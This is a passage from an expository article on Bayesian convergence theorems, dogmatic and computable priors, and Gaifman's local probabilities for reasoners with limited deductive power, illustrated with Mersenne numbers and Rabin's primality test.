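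A testing procedure may choose each test based on earlier results instead of following a fixed order. For example, a pollster may toss a coin to decide whether to interview the next person on a list. Both halves of the theorem still hold if the procedure separates the worlds in some set of probability 1.

### Whose probability 1?

Gaifman and Snir warn that, without further assumptions, the theorem gives no estimate of how long "the long run" is. They also warn that the probability in "with probability 1" is the person's own prior. They therefore call the result an "inner justification", which doesn't justify the choice of that prior.

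The second warning became the basis of an objection. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that the convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesians because they make a kind of arrogance compulsory. Anyone who satisfies the axioms must be certain that she will converge to the truth, even on problems where most possible sequences of evidence would keep her from doing so.

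Here is one of his problems in terms of coin tosses. Let E be the hypothesis that from some toss on, the coin always lands the same way. Any finite record is compatible with both E and its negation. Suppose Eve gives half of her probability to a fair coin and divides the other half among the sequences for which E is true, with a positive share for each. This is possible because there are only countably many of them. An adversary who controls the tosses can now do the following:

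1. Show heads again and again until Eve's probability for E is at least 1/2. This must happen, because the probability that a fair coin would produce the record halves with every toss, while one of the sequences in the other half of her prior keeps its full share.
2. Show an irregular pattern, of the kind a fair coin would produce, until her probability for E is below 1/2.
3. Return to step 1, and continue for ever.

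Eve never settles on whether E is true. Belot shows that sequences with this effect are typical in a topological sense. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite record can be extended to one that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a property is typical if the sequences without it form a meagre set. Eve succeeds only on a meagre set, but her prior gives that set probability 1.

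Topological typicality is an odd standard for coins, however. An adversary could use the same method to push the share of heads above 0.9 and then below 0.1, over and over, so a typical sequence has no limiting frequency of heads. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair seems right not to worry about that. Belot uses topology because a space of hypotheses usually comes with a notion of which sequences converge, but not with a natural measure of size. The objection has more force for an unexplained stream of zeros and ones than for coins, because someone who sees such a stream may have no reason to trust one probability measure over another.

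One reply is to drop countable additivity, which in Gaifman and Snir's framework would mean giving up clause 4. In 2016 Adam Elga pointed out that the objection doesn't affect Bayesians who reject countable additivity, because their axioms allow a person to doubt that she will converge. Kevin Kelly had already blamed countable additivity for a similar problem in 1996. According to a footnote in *Pride and Probability*, he complained that the set of sequences on which a Bayesian fails can be uncountable and still have probability 0.

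It also has drawbacks. Ruobin Gong and colleagues examined the modest priors that Elga, and later Nielsen and Stewart, gave as examples. They found that these priors are deceptive, meaning that the conditional probabilities can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Eve, by contrast, keeps changing her mind but never becomes certain of a falsehood about E. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that no merely finitely additive probability measure is computable, so an agent that has to compute its probabilities can't use Elga's reply.

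Another reply keeps countable additivity and tries to specify which worlds are the exceptions. Gaifman and Snir had already given a definition that helps with this. They call a world random relative to P and a class of sentences if every sentence in the class that has probability 1 is true in that world. If P describes a fair coin and the class includes "the share of heads tends to 1/2", the all-heads world isn't random. They show that Per Martin-Löf's and Claus-Peter Schnorr's standard definitions of a random sequence correspond to particular classes of sentences.

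Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, use notions of this kind to characterise the set on which convergence happens and its speed. For computable priors, the sequences that guarantee convergence are exactly the algorithmically random ones. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025), they use this result against sceptical arguments about the convergence theorems and argue that computable priors are a more realistic model of a reasoner. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, applies the same idea to merging. Two people who agree about which sequences are random expect the same statistical regularities in the data, and in that sense their priors are compatible.

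A computable agent therefore fails only on sequences that break some statistical law that the agent was certain of and that an algorithm can specify. But which sequences count as random still depends on the agent's prior, and in Belot's problem the set on which Eve succeeds remains meagre. *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando 2024) identifies several classes of problems for which convergence is typical in Belot's topological sense too, though this doesn't extend to all sufficiently complex problems. So the objection holds for some problems and not for others. It doesn't undermine the theorem itself, since Gaifman and Snir claimed only an inner justification.

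### A law that the prior rules out

Some of the exceptional worlds follow simple laws, which the person can never learn because the prior gives those laws probability 0. Gaifman and Snir call a prior dogmatic if it gives probability 0 to a consistent sentence. "Consistent" still means true in some world, and the negation of Con(PA) is true in none, so giving it probability 0 isn't dogmatic.

Every computable prior is dogmatic about some computable sequence of heads and tails. The proof constructs the sequence from the prior by always choosing the result that the prior doesn't favour. Hilary Putnam was the first to apply this kind of diagonal argument to probabilities, and Gaifman and Snir strengthened his result.

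Carol's prior gives a simple example. The record starts empty. If she gives heads on the next toss a probability of at most 1/2, the next entry is heads; otherwise it is tails.

| Toss | Carol's probability of heads, given the record | Result written down | Probability of that result | Probability of the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | tails | 1/3 | 1/6 |
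| 2 | 1/2 | heads | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 3/5 | tails | 2/5 | 1/30 |
| 4 | 1/2 | heads | 1/2 | 1/60 |
| 5 | 4/7 | tails | 3/7 | 1/140 |

The resulting tosses strictly alternate, and Carol can't learn this pattern. After a million tosses, she still gives the next alternation a probability of at most 1/2.

For an arbitrary computable prior the rule needs a small change. A machine can compute a probability to any accuracy, but if the probability is exactly 1/2, the machine may never find out that it isn't slightly more. Gaifman and Snir therefore fix a whole number k greater than 2 and work with approximations:

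1. Compute the probability of heads on the next toss, given the record so far, with an error of less than 1/(2k).
2. If the computed value is at most 1/2 + 1/(2k), write down heads. The true probability of heads is then less than 1/2 + 1/k.
3. If the computed value is greater than that, write down tails. The true probability of heads is then above 1/2, so the probability of tails is below 1/2.
4. Add the result to the record and go back to step 1.

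Each result has a conditional probability of less than 1/2 + 1/k, so the first m results together have a probability of less than (1/2 + 1/k)^m. With k = 4 this bound is (3/4)^m, which is about 0.056 after 10 tosses and 0.003 after 20. The hypothesis that the coin follows this sequence forever implies each finite record, so its probability must be 0. If some finite record already has probability 0, so does the whole sequence, and one can write down tails from then on.

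A machine that computes the prior can also compute the sequence. The hypothesis is a Π1 sentence of L of the form "for all v, H(v) if and only if λ(v)", where λ is a computable property of numbers. The construction also works at higher levels, where λ is Δn if the prior is Δn.

### The price of leaving more open

Once we know which sequence a prior misses, we can add it. Suppose Carol gives half of her probability to strict alternation, starting with heads, and half to her old prior. She can now learn alternation and everything she could learn before. But the new prior also has a diagonal sequence. The new prior gives heads on toss 0 a probability of 3/4, so the rule produces tails, which refutes the alternation hypothesis at once. After that, only her old prior affects the predictions, and the full sequence is tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, heads, tails and so on.

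Gaifman and Snir prove that repairs of this kind are always possible without raising the level of complexity. For every Δn prior, another Δn prior gives probability 1 to some sentence that the original gives probability 0. The average of the two is also Δn, and it gives positive probability to every sentence that the original did, and to at least one more. Therefore, no Δn prior is the least dogmatic at its level.

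A computable prior can even give positive probability to infinitely many laws at once, provided that a machine can list them. For any computable list of sequences, such as all those that repeat a fixed block forever, assigning the sequences weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on produces such a prior. No such list can contain every computable sequence, because it always omits the diagonal sequence.

Only a more complex prior can leave all of them open. For each n, Gaifman and Snir construct a Δ(n+1) prior that leaves open everything that at least one Δn prior leaves open. They list all Δn priors and mix them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The extra level of complexity comes from making the list.

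The computable priors are one example. It's easy to list all programs, but many of them never produce an output for some sentence, or produce numbers that can't be probabilities. The construction follows each program step by step. If it finds a fault, it ignores the rest of the program's output and fills in the remaining values so that they still form a probability. No algorithm can decide whether a program will ever produce an output (this is a halting problem), but a machine can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. The mixture is therefore limit-computable but not computable. It gives positive probability to every computable sequence of heads and tails, because a prior that is certain of one such sequence is itself computable. The mixture's own diagonal sequence is only limit-computable.

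If L has empirical predicates but no empirical function symbols, a related construction gives a Δ2 prior that assigns positive probability to every consistent Π1 sentence of L. A Π1 sentence states that some easily checked property holds of every number. For each consistent Π1 sentence ψ, Gaifman and Snir build a prior that gives ψ probability 1. They go through the atomic sentences H(0), H(1), H(2), ... in order. If ψ and the earlier choices allow both heads and tails, each gets half of the remaining probability, and if they allow only one, it gets all of it. They then mix these priors with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

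The difficult step is to determine which finite records are consistent with ψ. By compactness, a Π1 sentence is consistent with a finite record exactly when every finite set of its instances is, and a machine can check each set. A search through these sets will find any conflict but never ends if there is none, so consistency is limit-computable and the prior is again Δ2. A computable prior can't give positive probability to every consistent Π1 sentence, because it gives probability 0 to its diagonal hypothesis, which is such a sentence.

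### A sentence that every definable prior rules out

Moving up through the levels never removes dogmatism completely. Gaifman and Snir describe a single consistent sentence τ that has probability 0 under every definable prior, at any level.

The sentence τ describes a coin whose tosses report arithmetical truth. Toss n lands heads if n is the code of a true sentence of L0 and tails otherwise. L can express this without already having a definition of truth, because τ only has to state how the tosses are related to one another:

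- Heads comes up only at numbers that code sentences of L0.
- At a sentence without quantifiers or connectives, heads comes up exactly when a calculation shows the sentence to be true.
- Heads comes up at not-φ exactly when tails comes up at φ.
- Heads comes up at "φ and ψ" exactly when it comes up at both φ and ψ.
- Heads comes up at "for all u, φ(u)" exactly when it comes up at φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on.

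The last condition makes τ a Π2 sentence. If H is the only empirical symbol, τ is true in exactly one world. In that world the toss for "2^67 − 1 is prime" lands tails, the toss for Con(PA) lands heads, and the toss for the twin prime conjecture lands heads if the conjecture is true.

Suppose P gives τ a positive probability. For any sentence φ of L0, the probability of "τ, and the toss for φ lands heads" is P(τ) if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. So φ is true exactly when this probability is positive. If P were definable, its values on these Π2 sentences would be definable too, and so arithmetical truth would be definable in the language of arithmetic. Tarski's theorem rules this out, so P(τ) = 0 for every definable P.

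So someone with a definable prior must be certain that no series of coin tosses will ever match the arithmetical truths, even though she gives each of those truths probability 1. These beliefs are compatible because clause 2 gives the truths probability 1 directly, whatever her probabilities for the coin. To leave τ open, her probabilities for the coin would have to carry the information about which arithmetical sentences are true, and no definable assignment to elementary sentences can do that.

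With an empirical function symbol F, even a Π1 sentence has this effect. F(n) = 0 marks a sentence as true. When "for all u, φ(u)" is false, F(n) identifies a counterexample, so the extra quantifier is unnecessary. The Δ2 prior for Π1 sentences therefore requires a language without empirical function symbols.

Some priors aren't dogmatic at all. L has countably many sentences, so we can list the consistent ones, choose for each a world in which it is true, and give the chosen worlds weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The resulting prior satisfies all four clauses and gives every consistent sentence a positive probability. It isn't definable at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy, because it gives τ a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

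Gaifman and Snir expected the same trade-off between dogmatism and complexity to reappear on finer scales among the computable priors, where they thought it would be more interesting. For example, they asked whether a primitive recursive prior could give positive probability to every hypothesis that F equals a particular primitive recursive function. (A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before the loop starts.) They knew the trade-off can fail for artificially chosen classes of functions, and left the question open for natural ones.

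## Gaifman's probabilities for a reasoner with limited deductive power (2004)

In Gaifman and Snir's framework, a person can be unsure how a coin will land but not whether 2^67 − 1 is prime. Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, looked for probabilities that would allow both kinds of uncertainty. He required a reasoner to be coherent only over a finite set of sentences, and only with respect to proofs that stay inside that set, so she no longer has to see every consequence of what she accepts.

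### No possible world for Mersenne

Gaifman begins with his own 1964 approach, which also leaves no room for doubt about whether a particular number is prime. Philosophers often picture an intermediate probability as weight spread over possible worlds. That picture can't represent doubt about whether 2^67 − 1 is prime, because the number is prime in no possible world. Mersenne believed that it was prime, and Édouard Lucas did not show that it is composite until 1876. Lucas did not find the factors, which Frank Nelson Cole presented in 1903.

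Non-standard models, which made room for doubt about Con(PA), don't help here, because every model of PA agrees with Cole's multiplication.

The philosopher Isaac Levi treated such mistakes as failures to live up to a commitment. In his view, someone who fully accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to all their consequences, and if she misses one, she needs a remedy, such as more training or a better calculating aid. Gaifman does not consider limited deductive power such a failure. Every real reasoner has limited time and memory, and Gaifman wants an account of how to reason well within those limits. He also cites his result with Snir that less dogmatic priors are harder to compute.

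Levi can accept that nobody should spend a lifetime factoring one number, so the dispute is about someone who hasn't done the calculation. Full coherence requires her probability to be 0 or 1, which doesn't help her until she knows which. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, had already called this treatment of logical ignorance absurd. He thought that not knowing the least prime above one million was no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

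### Coherence inside a finite set

Let S be a finite set of arithmetical sentences that a person is considering. She accepts some of them as starting points, such as axioms of PA and, in the examples below, theorems she has already learned. A local proof is a list of sentences in S, each of which is a starting point or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. A local proof of ψ from φ may also use φ as a starting point. Every sentence with a local proof is a theorem of PA, but many theorems in S may have no local proof, because their ordinary proofs use sentences outside S.

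The notation φ ≤ ψ means that there is a local proof of ψ from φ. If φ ≤ ψ and ψ ≤ χ, then φ ≤ χ, because joining the two proofs gives a proof that still uses only sentences in S. Two sentences are locally equivalent if each has a local proof from the other. The local algebra treats locally equivalent sentences as a single element and combines elements by "and", "or" and "not".

A local probability P follows the usual rules, with local proof in place of proof. For the sentences in S, the rules come to four conditions:

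1. P(φ) lies between 0 and 1, and P(not-φ) = 1 − P(φ) whenever S contains both sentences.
2. If φ has a local proof, then P(φ) = 1.
3. If S contains φ, ψ and "φ or ψ", and local proofs from φ and ψ together lead to a contradiction, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).
4. If φ ≤ ψ, then P(φ) ≤ P(ψ), so locally equivalent sentences have the same probability.

In ordinary coherence, condition 4 follows from the rules about proof and addition, but the derivation uses compounds such as "φ or not-ψ", which S might not contain.

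For a small example, let A be "2^67 − 1 is prime" and let B be "no prime below 1,000 divides 2^67 − 1". Let S consist of six sentences: A, not-A, B, not-B, "if A then B" and "A or not-B". The person accepts "if A then B" as a starting point. For A she uses the earlier estimate of 1 in 23, and for B the fact that about 16.2% of odd numbers have no prime factor below 1,000. Her probabilities are therefore:

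| Sentence | Local probability | Value if P is coherent over PA |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.043 | 0 |
| not-A | 0.957 | 1 |
| B | 0.162 | 1 |
| not-B | 0.838 | 0 |
| "if A then B" | 1 | 1 |
| "A or not-B" | 0.881 | 0 |

All four conditions hold. There is a local proof of B from A, and A's probability is lower than B's. A and not-B lead to a contradiction, and their probabilities add up to 0.043 + 0.838 = 0.881, which is less than 1. PA proves B, but the proof uses divisions that aren't in S, so she may give B a low probability.

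These conditions are weak if many compounds are missing from S. Suppose S contains the sentences "n leaves remainder 0 on division by 3", "n leaves remainder 1" and "n leaves remainder 2", but none of their disjunctions. A person could then assign probability 1/2 to each sentence without violating any condition.

Gaifman also has a version in which S is closed under the Boolean connectives, so it contains every compound of its basic sentences. There are infinitely many compounds, but each corresponds to a set of rows in a truth table, which has only 2^n rows for n basic sentences. The starting points eliminate some of the rows, and P divides a total weight of 1 among the rest. In this version, the three remainders can no longer each have probability 1/2.

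### When the set grows

A person can enlarge S by adding sentences and calculations. This may give local proofs to some sentences that had none, and Gaifman's rule is to condition the old probabilities on those sentences.

Suppose the person in the example divides 2^67 − 1 by each of the 167 odd primes below 1,000 and adds the divisions to S. This gives her a local proof of B. She discards the rows in which B is false and rescales the others, so her probability for A rises from 0.043 to 0.043/0.162, or about 0.27. If she later adds Cole's multiplication, she has a local proof of not-A, and conditioning on it reduces her probability for A to 0.

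| A | B | At the start | After the 167 divisions | After Cole's multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.043 | 0.27 | 0 |
| true | false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| false | true | 0.119 | 0.73 | 1 |
| false | false | 0.838 | 0 | 0 |

Correct calculations raised her probability for a false claim, but this was reasonable because most composite numbers of that size have a factor below 1,000.

The rule fails if the newly provable sentence had probability 0. For example, a follower of Mersenne who was completely certain of A would have no conditional probabilities given not-A. The rule also does not specify a probability for a new sentence that has no local proof.

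A person can now learn about Con(PA) from its instances in the same way, which ordinary coherence didn't allow. Let K be the sentence that no number below some large bound codes a proof of 0 = 1. If S doesn't contain the calculations that prove K, she can give K probability 0.95 and Con(PA) probability 0.90. After she carries out the calculations, K has a local proof and the probability of Con(PA) rises to 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. No enlargement of S by theorems of PA will settle Con(PA). A number theorist who gives the twin prime conjecture probability 0.95 can also be locally coherent, provided that S contains neither a local proof nor a local refutation of it.

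### Why the limit is on sentences

Limiting the length of proofs instead wouldn't produce an algebra on which to define probabilities, because the resulting consequence relation isn't transitive. Suppose a person counts one sentence as a consequence of another only if there is a proof of at most 100 lines. If it takes 80 lines to get from φ to ψ and another 80 from ψ to χ, then χ may not count as a consequence of φ.

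The rules of probability would also defeat the limit on proof length. They would require P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) and P(ψ) ≤ P(χ), and therefore P(φ) ≤ P(χ), even though the proof of χ from φ exceeds the limit. A million-line proof is a chain of short steps, so if every sentence in it has a probability and each step constrains the next, the person must be certain of the theorem. Assigning probabilities only to sentences in S breaks the chain wherever a step falls outside S.

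### Two earlier proposals

Ian Hacking (1967), in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, weakened coherence by replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Her bets are then irrational only if she knows enough to rule out every case in which she doesn't lose. Hacking noted that someone can know φ, know "if φ then ψ" and know how to use modus ponens, yet not know ψ because she hasn't combined them. His account allows for this lapse, but Gaifman's doesn't if φ, ψ and "if φ then ψ" are all in S, because the starting points and S fix all the deductive constraints, whether or not she has noticed them. Garber objected to tying coherence to a person's logical knowledge because doing so leaves little mathematical structure and relies on the philosophically difficult notion of knowledge.

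Garber started from a puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained the anomalous motion of Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for over half a century. If Einstein was already certain of this evidence, e, conditioning on it couldn't raise his probability for his theory, h. Garber answered that Einstein had instead learned that h entails e.

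To represent this, Garber uses a small language for the problem at hand and treats each hypothesis and each piece of evidence as an atomic sentence. He adds further atomic sentences of the form "A entails B", whose content the probabilities need not reflect. Coherence then requires certainty only of truth-functional tautologies. One extra condition connects the new sentences to their meaning:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

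This rules out cases in which A is true, A entails B and B is false. Garber proves that it still permits a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for every entailment sentence, except those in which a tautology entails a contradiction.

In his numerical example, e has probability 1, and h and "h entails e" each have probability 0.4. Their conjunction has probability 0.3, so learning the entailment raises the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. But Garber's conditions also allow the probability of h to fall. If the conjunction has probability 0.1 and the other values stay the same, learning the entailment lowers it to 0.25. Garber says it would take historical work to find out whether scientists such as Einstein had the right initial probabilities. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that this approach and its successors have serious internal difficulties and can't solve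 the puzzle.

For arithmetic, Gaifman's approach has the advantage that deductive links constrain the probabilities directly. For example, "2^p − 1 is prime for every p on Mersenne's list" entails "2^67 − 1 is prime". In Garber's language, someone who isn't certain of this entailment may give the general claim a higher probability than the particular one. Gaifman's approach rules this out once S contains the short proof of the particular claim from the general one.

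Gaifman's updating rule does worse on Garber's puzzle. If e has probability 1, then so does "if h then e", and a new local proof of that conditional changes nothing. Garber made this objection to a different model of logical learning, in which a person simply restores coherence after discovering an entailment. The problem can be avoided for arithmetical sentences, because arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. S can therefore contain a sentence stating that there is a proof of e from h, and the person can condition on that sentence.

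### Rabin's primality test

Gaifman's main example is a test that Michael Rabin developed in the 1970s. It can show that a large number is composite without finding a factor. For an odd number n, the test works as follows:

1. Write n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd.
2. Choose a number b at random from 1 to n − 1.
3. Divide b^d, b^(2d), b^(4d) and so on, up to b^(2^(s−1)d), by n and note the remainders.
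4. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither is the case, n is composite, and b is called a witness.

Rabin proved that if n is composite, at least three quarters of the possible choices of b are witnesses. For n = 15, 12 of the 14 choices are witnesses. A prime has no witnesses, so it always passes. A composite number passes k independent tests with probability at most 4^−k.

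It is tempting to conclude that a number that has passed k tests is composite with a probability of at most 4^−k. Gaifman points out that this is a mistake. The figure 4^−k limits the probability of passing for a composite number, and the probability that a number is composite, given that it passed, also depends on how common primes are. Near 2^1000, there are about 692 composite numbers for every prime. Five tests let through at most 1 in 1,024 of the composites, which could still be 0.68 composites for every prime. The bound therefore guarantees only that a number near 2^1000 that passes five tests is prime with a probability of about 0.6, not 0.999. (Most composites have many more witnesses than the theorem guarantees, so the test does better in practice.)

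The correct calculation uses Bayes' theorem. Let h be "the number is prime", let e be "the number passed ten tests", and let r be the prior odds P(h)/P(not-h). Then:

P(not-h | e) / P(h | e) = (P(e | not-h) / P(e | h)) × (1/r) ≤ 4^−10 / r.

The inequality holds because P(e | h) = 1 and P(e | not-h) is at most 4^−10. P(h | e) is at most 1, so P(not-h | e) is no larger than the ratio on the left. It follows that

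P(h | e) ≥ 1 − 4^−10 / r.

Suppose someone draws a number at random between 2^100 and 2^1000. By the prime number theorem, the odds that it is prime are about 1 to 691, so r is greater than 1/1,024 = 2^−10. If the number passes ten tests, the probability that it is prime is therefore above 1 − 4^−10 × 2^10 = 1 − 2^−10, or about 0.999.

This much is consistent with ordinary coherence, because the sentence h is about whichever number comes up, and PA doesn't determine which number that will be.

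### From a random number to a named one

Rabin reported that 2^400 − 593 had passed his test. A P that is coherent over PA must give "2^400 − 593 is prime" probability 0 or 1, so the ten tests become irrelevant once a person knows that this is the number. Gaifman argues that a reasoner with limited deductive power can carry over the probability from the random draw and also give "2^400 − 593 is prime" a probability above 1 − 2^−10.

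For this to be coherent, S must not contain a proof that settles the question. It can contain Rabin's theorem, the results of the ten tests and the general rule that n is prime if no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. A brute-force proof from that rule would also need a separate sentence for each possible divisor, such as "2 does not divide 2^400 − 593" and "3 does not divide 2^400 − 593". There are about 2^200 of these sentences, and nearly all of them are missing from S. Another brute-force proof would use Rabin's theorem, which implies that n is prime if more than a quarter of the possible choices of b aren't witnesses. That proof would need the results of about 2^398 tests, and S contains only ten.

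Gaifman defends the step from the random number to the named one with an argument about numbered stones. Suppose 70% of the numbered stones in a heap have some hidden property. Someone draws a stone at random and sees that it is number 379. The number identifies the stone, which either has the property or lacks it. But if she knows nothing that connects the numbers with the property, her probability that the stone has it should remain 0.7. Likewise, learning that the random number is 2^400 − 593 shouldn't change her probability that it is prime if she can't use that description to work out whether it is.

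The analogy is imperfect because a stone's label contains no information about the hidden property, whereas someone with unlimited time could use "2^400 − 593" to determine whether the number is prime. Some of that information is easy to use. Anyone can see that the number is odd, and if it had ended in 4, anyone could have seen that it wasn't prime, which would have reduced the probability to 0. The argument therefore works only after the person has accounted for whatever S lets her infer from the description. Here, oddness makes primality more likely, so the bound still holds.

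The choice of range matters less than it might seem. A uniform draw from 2^100 to 2^1000 would almost never produce a number as small as 2^400, because nearly all the numbers are much larger. But primes are more common among smaller numbers. Near 2^400, the odds that a number is prime are about 1 to 276, which would improve the bound to roughly 1 − 0.00026.

### Choosing S and seeing everything in it

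Gaifman's conditions don't specify which theorems or calculations belong in S, and different choices can lead to different probabilities for the same sentence. In the toy example, the person did 167 divisions to prove B. Fermat knew that every prime factor of 2^67 − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 134, and 269 is the only prime below 1,000 that does. If her S had included this theorem, she could have proved B with a single division, and it would have been odd to start with a probability of only 0.162.

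Gaifman accepts that subjective probabilities change with the context, which includes S. This makes it hard to criticise someone who protects a belief by leaving the calculation that refutes it out of S. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, also let probabilities depend on context, but within a theory of decisions. They represent one state of mind by several probability functions, each for a different choice condition, and their requirement of local coherence makes more of the obvious logical facts available as a person's attention moves.

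The other idealisation is that the person sees every local proof. This is a modest demand if S is a plain list, because she can go through the list repeatedly, marking whatever follows from the sentences already marked, until a pass adds nothing new. No local proof needs more lines than S has sentences.

This can demand an enormous amount of the reasoner when S is closed under the Boolean connectives. Suppose that in 1880 someone has learned from Lucas that 2^67 − 1 is composite. Let p be its smallest factor greater than 1, and let q be (2^67 − 1)/p. S contains several thousand basic sentences, which state the binary digits of p and q and every digit and carry in their long multiplication. The starting points are the rules of multiplication, that the product is 2^67 − 1, and that p is greater than 1 and no greater than q. Only one row of the truth table satisfies all of them. P must therefore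 assign probability 1 to the correct value of every digit of both factors, 23 years before Cole presented them.

The plain list requires a realistic amount of effort, but it allows each of the three remainders to have probability 1/2. The closed set rules this out, but it can require a person to solve problems that nobody can solve in practice.

### Bets on impossible cases

In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane criticize Hacking, Garber and Gaifman's shared strategy of relaxing the requirements on what a person's probabilities cover. They prefer to keep full coherence as the standard and measure how far someone falls short of it by comparing the loss a bookmaker can guarantee with the size of the bets.

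One difficulty with the strategy is that it leaves some payoffs undefined. In ordinary decision theory, a bet has a definite payoff in every possible case. If a case where 2^67 − 1 is prime counts as possible, a ticket that pays a dollar if the number is prime pays a dollar in that case. But a contract might pay, in dollars, the difference between 2^67 − 1 and 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The two numbers are equal, so the contract is worthless, but in the impossible case they would have to differ, and nothing determines by how much.

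A defender of local probabilities can restrict the bets. If each ticket pays a fixed sum, written as a plain numeral, when a given sentence in S is true, then every row of the truth table settles every ticket. When S is closed under the connectives, someone whose probabilities satisfy the conditions never accepts a finite set of such bets that loses in every remaining row, so a bookmaker who reasons only within S can't be sure of a profit. A bookmaker with Cole's factors can, but so can one who has already seen how a coin landed, and nobody calls the person who bets against that second bookmaker incoherent. The comparison removes only part of the difficulty, because the bettor who lacks the factors could have found them by thought alone.

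MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, combines probability with the theory of algorithms to develop the idea of fair bets under deductive uncertainty. He also considers arbitrage, or guaranteed profit, among traders with limited computational resources. This answers the betting objection more directly than choosing S does, because it limits what the bookmaker can compute.

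A measure of guaranteed loss has its own problem with decidable sentences. Suppose someone before 1876 estimates the chance that a Mersenne number is prime from its size and the fact that it is odd. She gives 2^67 − 1 a probability of 0.043 and 2^61 − 1 a probability of 0.047. The first number is composite, so a bookmaker who knows this can sell her a ticket that pays a dollar if it is prime, for a certain gain of 4.3 cents. The second is prime, so he can buy such a ticket from her for 4.7 cents, for a certain gain of 95.3 cents. She reasoned the same way both times, but her losses differ because the measure depends on how far her probabilities were from the truth. It shows little about how well she used the information she had.

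### Where the first numbers come from

The value 0.043 for A came from using the prime number theorem and treating 2^67 − 1 as a typical odd number. Gaifman's conditions require neither step, and they also permit 0.9 for A as long as B gets at least 0.9. Rabin's test shows how to choose probabilities when they come from a random draw, but no one can draw Con(PA) or the twin prime conjecture at random from a population of known composition.

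The conditions don't require anyone to learn from patterns either. By 1880, mathematicians knew that 2^p − 1 is prime for p = 2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19 and 31, and composite for 11, 23, 29 and several other prime exponents. A person might take these results as evidence about whether 2^67 − 1 is prime. But the conditions also allow her to start with probabilities that treat the cases as independent, and then conditioning on all the earlier results doesn't change her probability for A. By contrast, the algorithm in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it can evaluate the sentences.

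## Two priors over all sentences and a limit on computing them (2012–2013)

Gaifman's local conditions don't determine which probabilities a reasoner should start with. In 2012, Hutter and colleagues and Abram Demski each proposed a prior over all sentences. Both priors are fully coherent, so they again require logical omniscience. The prior from Hutter and colleagues satisfies the Gaifman condition, but no machine's guesses can converge to it. Demski drops the condition and gets a prior that a machine's guesses can converge to. In 2013, Demski and Will Sawin proved a theorem about what is lost in trying to combine these two advantages.

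### Positive probability for whatever is possible

Conditioning cannot raise a probability of 0, so Hutter and colleagues want a prior to give positive probability to every sentence that could turn out to be true. They name this requirement after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held in 1843 that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, is physically impossible. This implies that a possible event singled out in advance must have positive probability.

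The requirement has two versions. The strong Cournot condition requires positive probability for every sentence that has a model, while the plain Cournot condition requires it only for sentences that have a separating model. "Separating" is the paper's term for well-named, meaning that every false universal statement has a named counterexample. The paper uses higher-order logic, whose variables can also range over properties and functions. It defines a model as separating if, whenever two terms of the language stand for different functions, some named argument gives them different values. This definition provides the named counterexamples because "everything is φ" means that φ is the same function as the property that always holds. If the statement is false, the two functions differ on some named argument, and that argument is a counterexample.

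The strong version conflicts with the Gaifman condition. Suppose a language has a single name, a, and a single predicate, "is red". The sentence "a is red, but not everything is red" has a model with two objects. Because a is the only name, the Gaifman condition gives "everything is red" the same probability as "a is red". The sentence's probability is the difference between the two, which is 0.

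The same conflict arises in arithmetic. Let Q be the conjunction of a few axioms that suffice for every calculation with numerals. The sentence "Q, and not-Con(PA)" has a non-standard model, so the strong version requires it to have positive probability. But it has no separating model, because every arithmetical sentence has its ordinary truth value in a separating model of Q. The Gaifman condition therefore gives it probability 0, which the plain Cournot condition allows.

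Whether a model is separating depends on what the language can name. Hutter and colleagues give the example of a model containing the ordinary numbers and a chain of non-standard ones that is endless in both directions. A predicate B holds of everything except one non-standard number c. No numeral names c, so checking named instances can't reveal the counterexample, as with Ben's unnamed toss, and the model isn't separating. If we add an operator that means "the one thing such that", then "the one thing that is not B" names c. The numbers before and after c also get names, and the model becomes separating for statements about numbers. But the Gaifman condition then has to cover the new names too, so checking 0, 1, 2 and so on is no longer enough to confirm a universal statement, even in the limit. Hutter and colleagues found no way to avoid this and leave the operator out of their logic.

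### A prior made by mixing models

For any language with countably many symbols, some P satisfies both the Gaifman condition and the plain Cournot condition. The proof constructs one:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model as χ1, χ2, χ3, ...
2. For each χi, choose one separating model in which it is true.
3. Give the model chosen for χi the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1.
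4. Let P(φ) be the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true.

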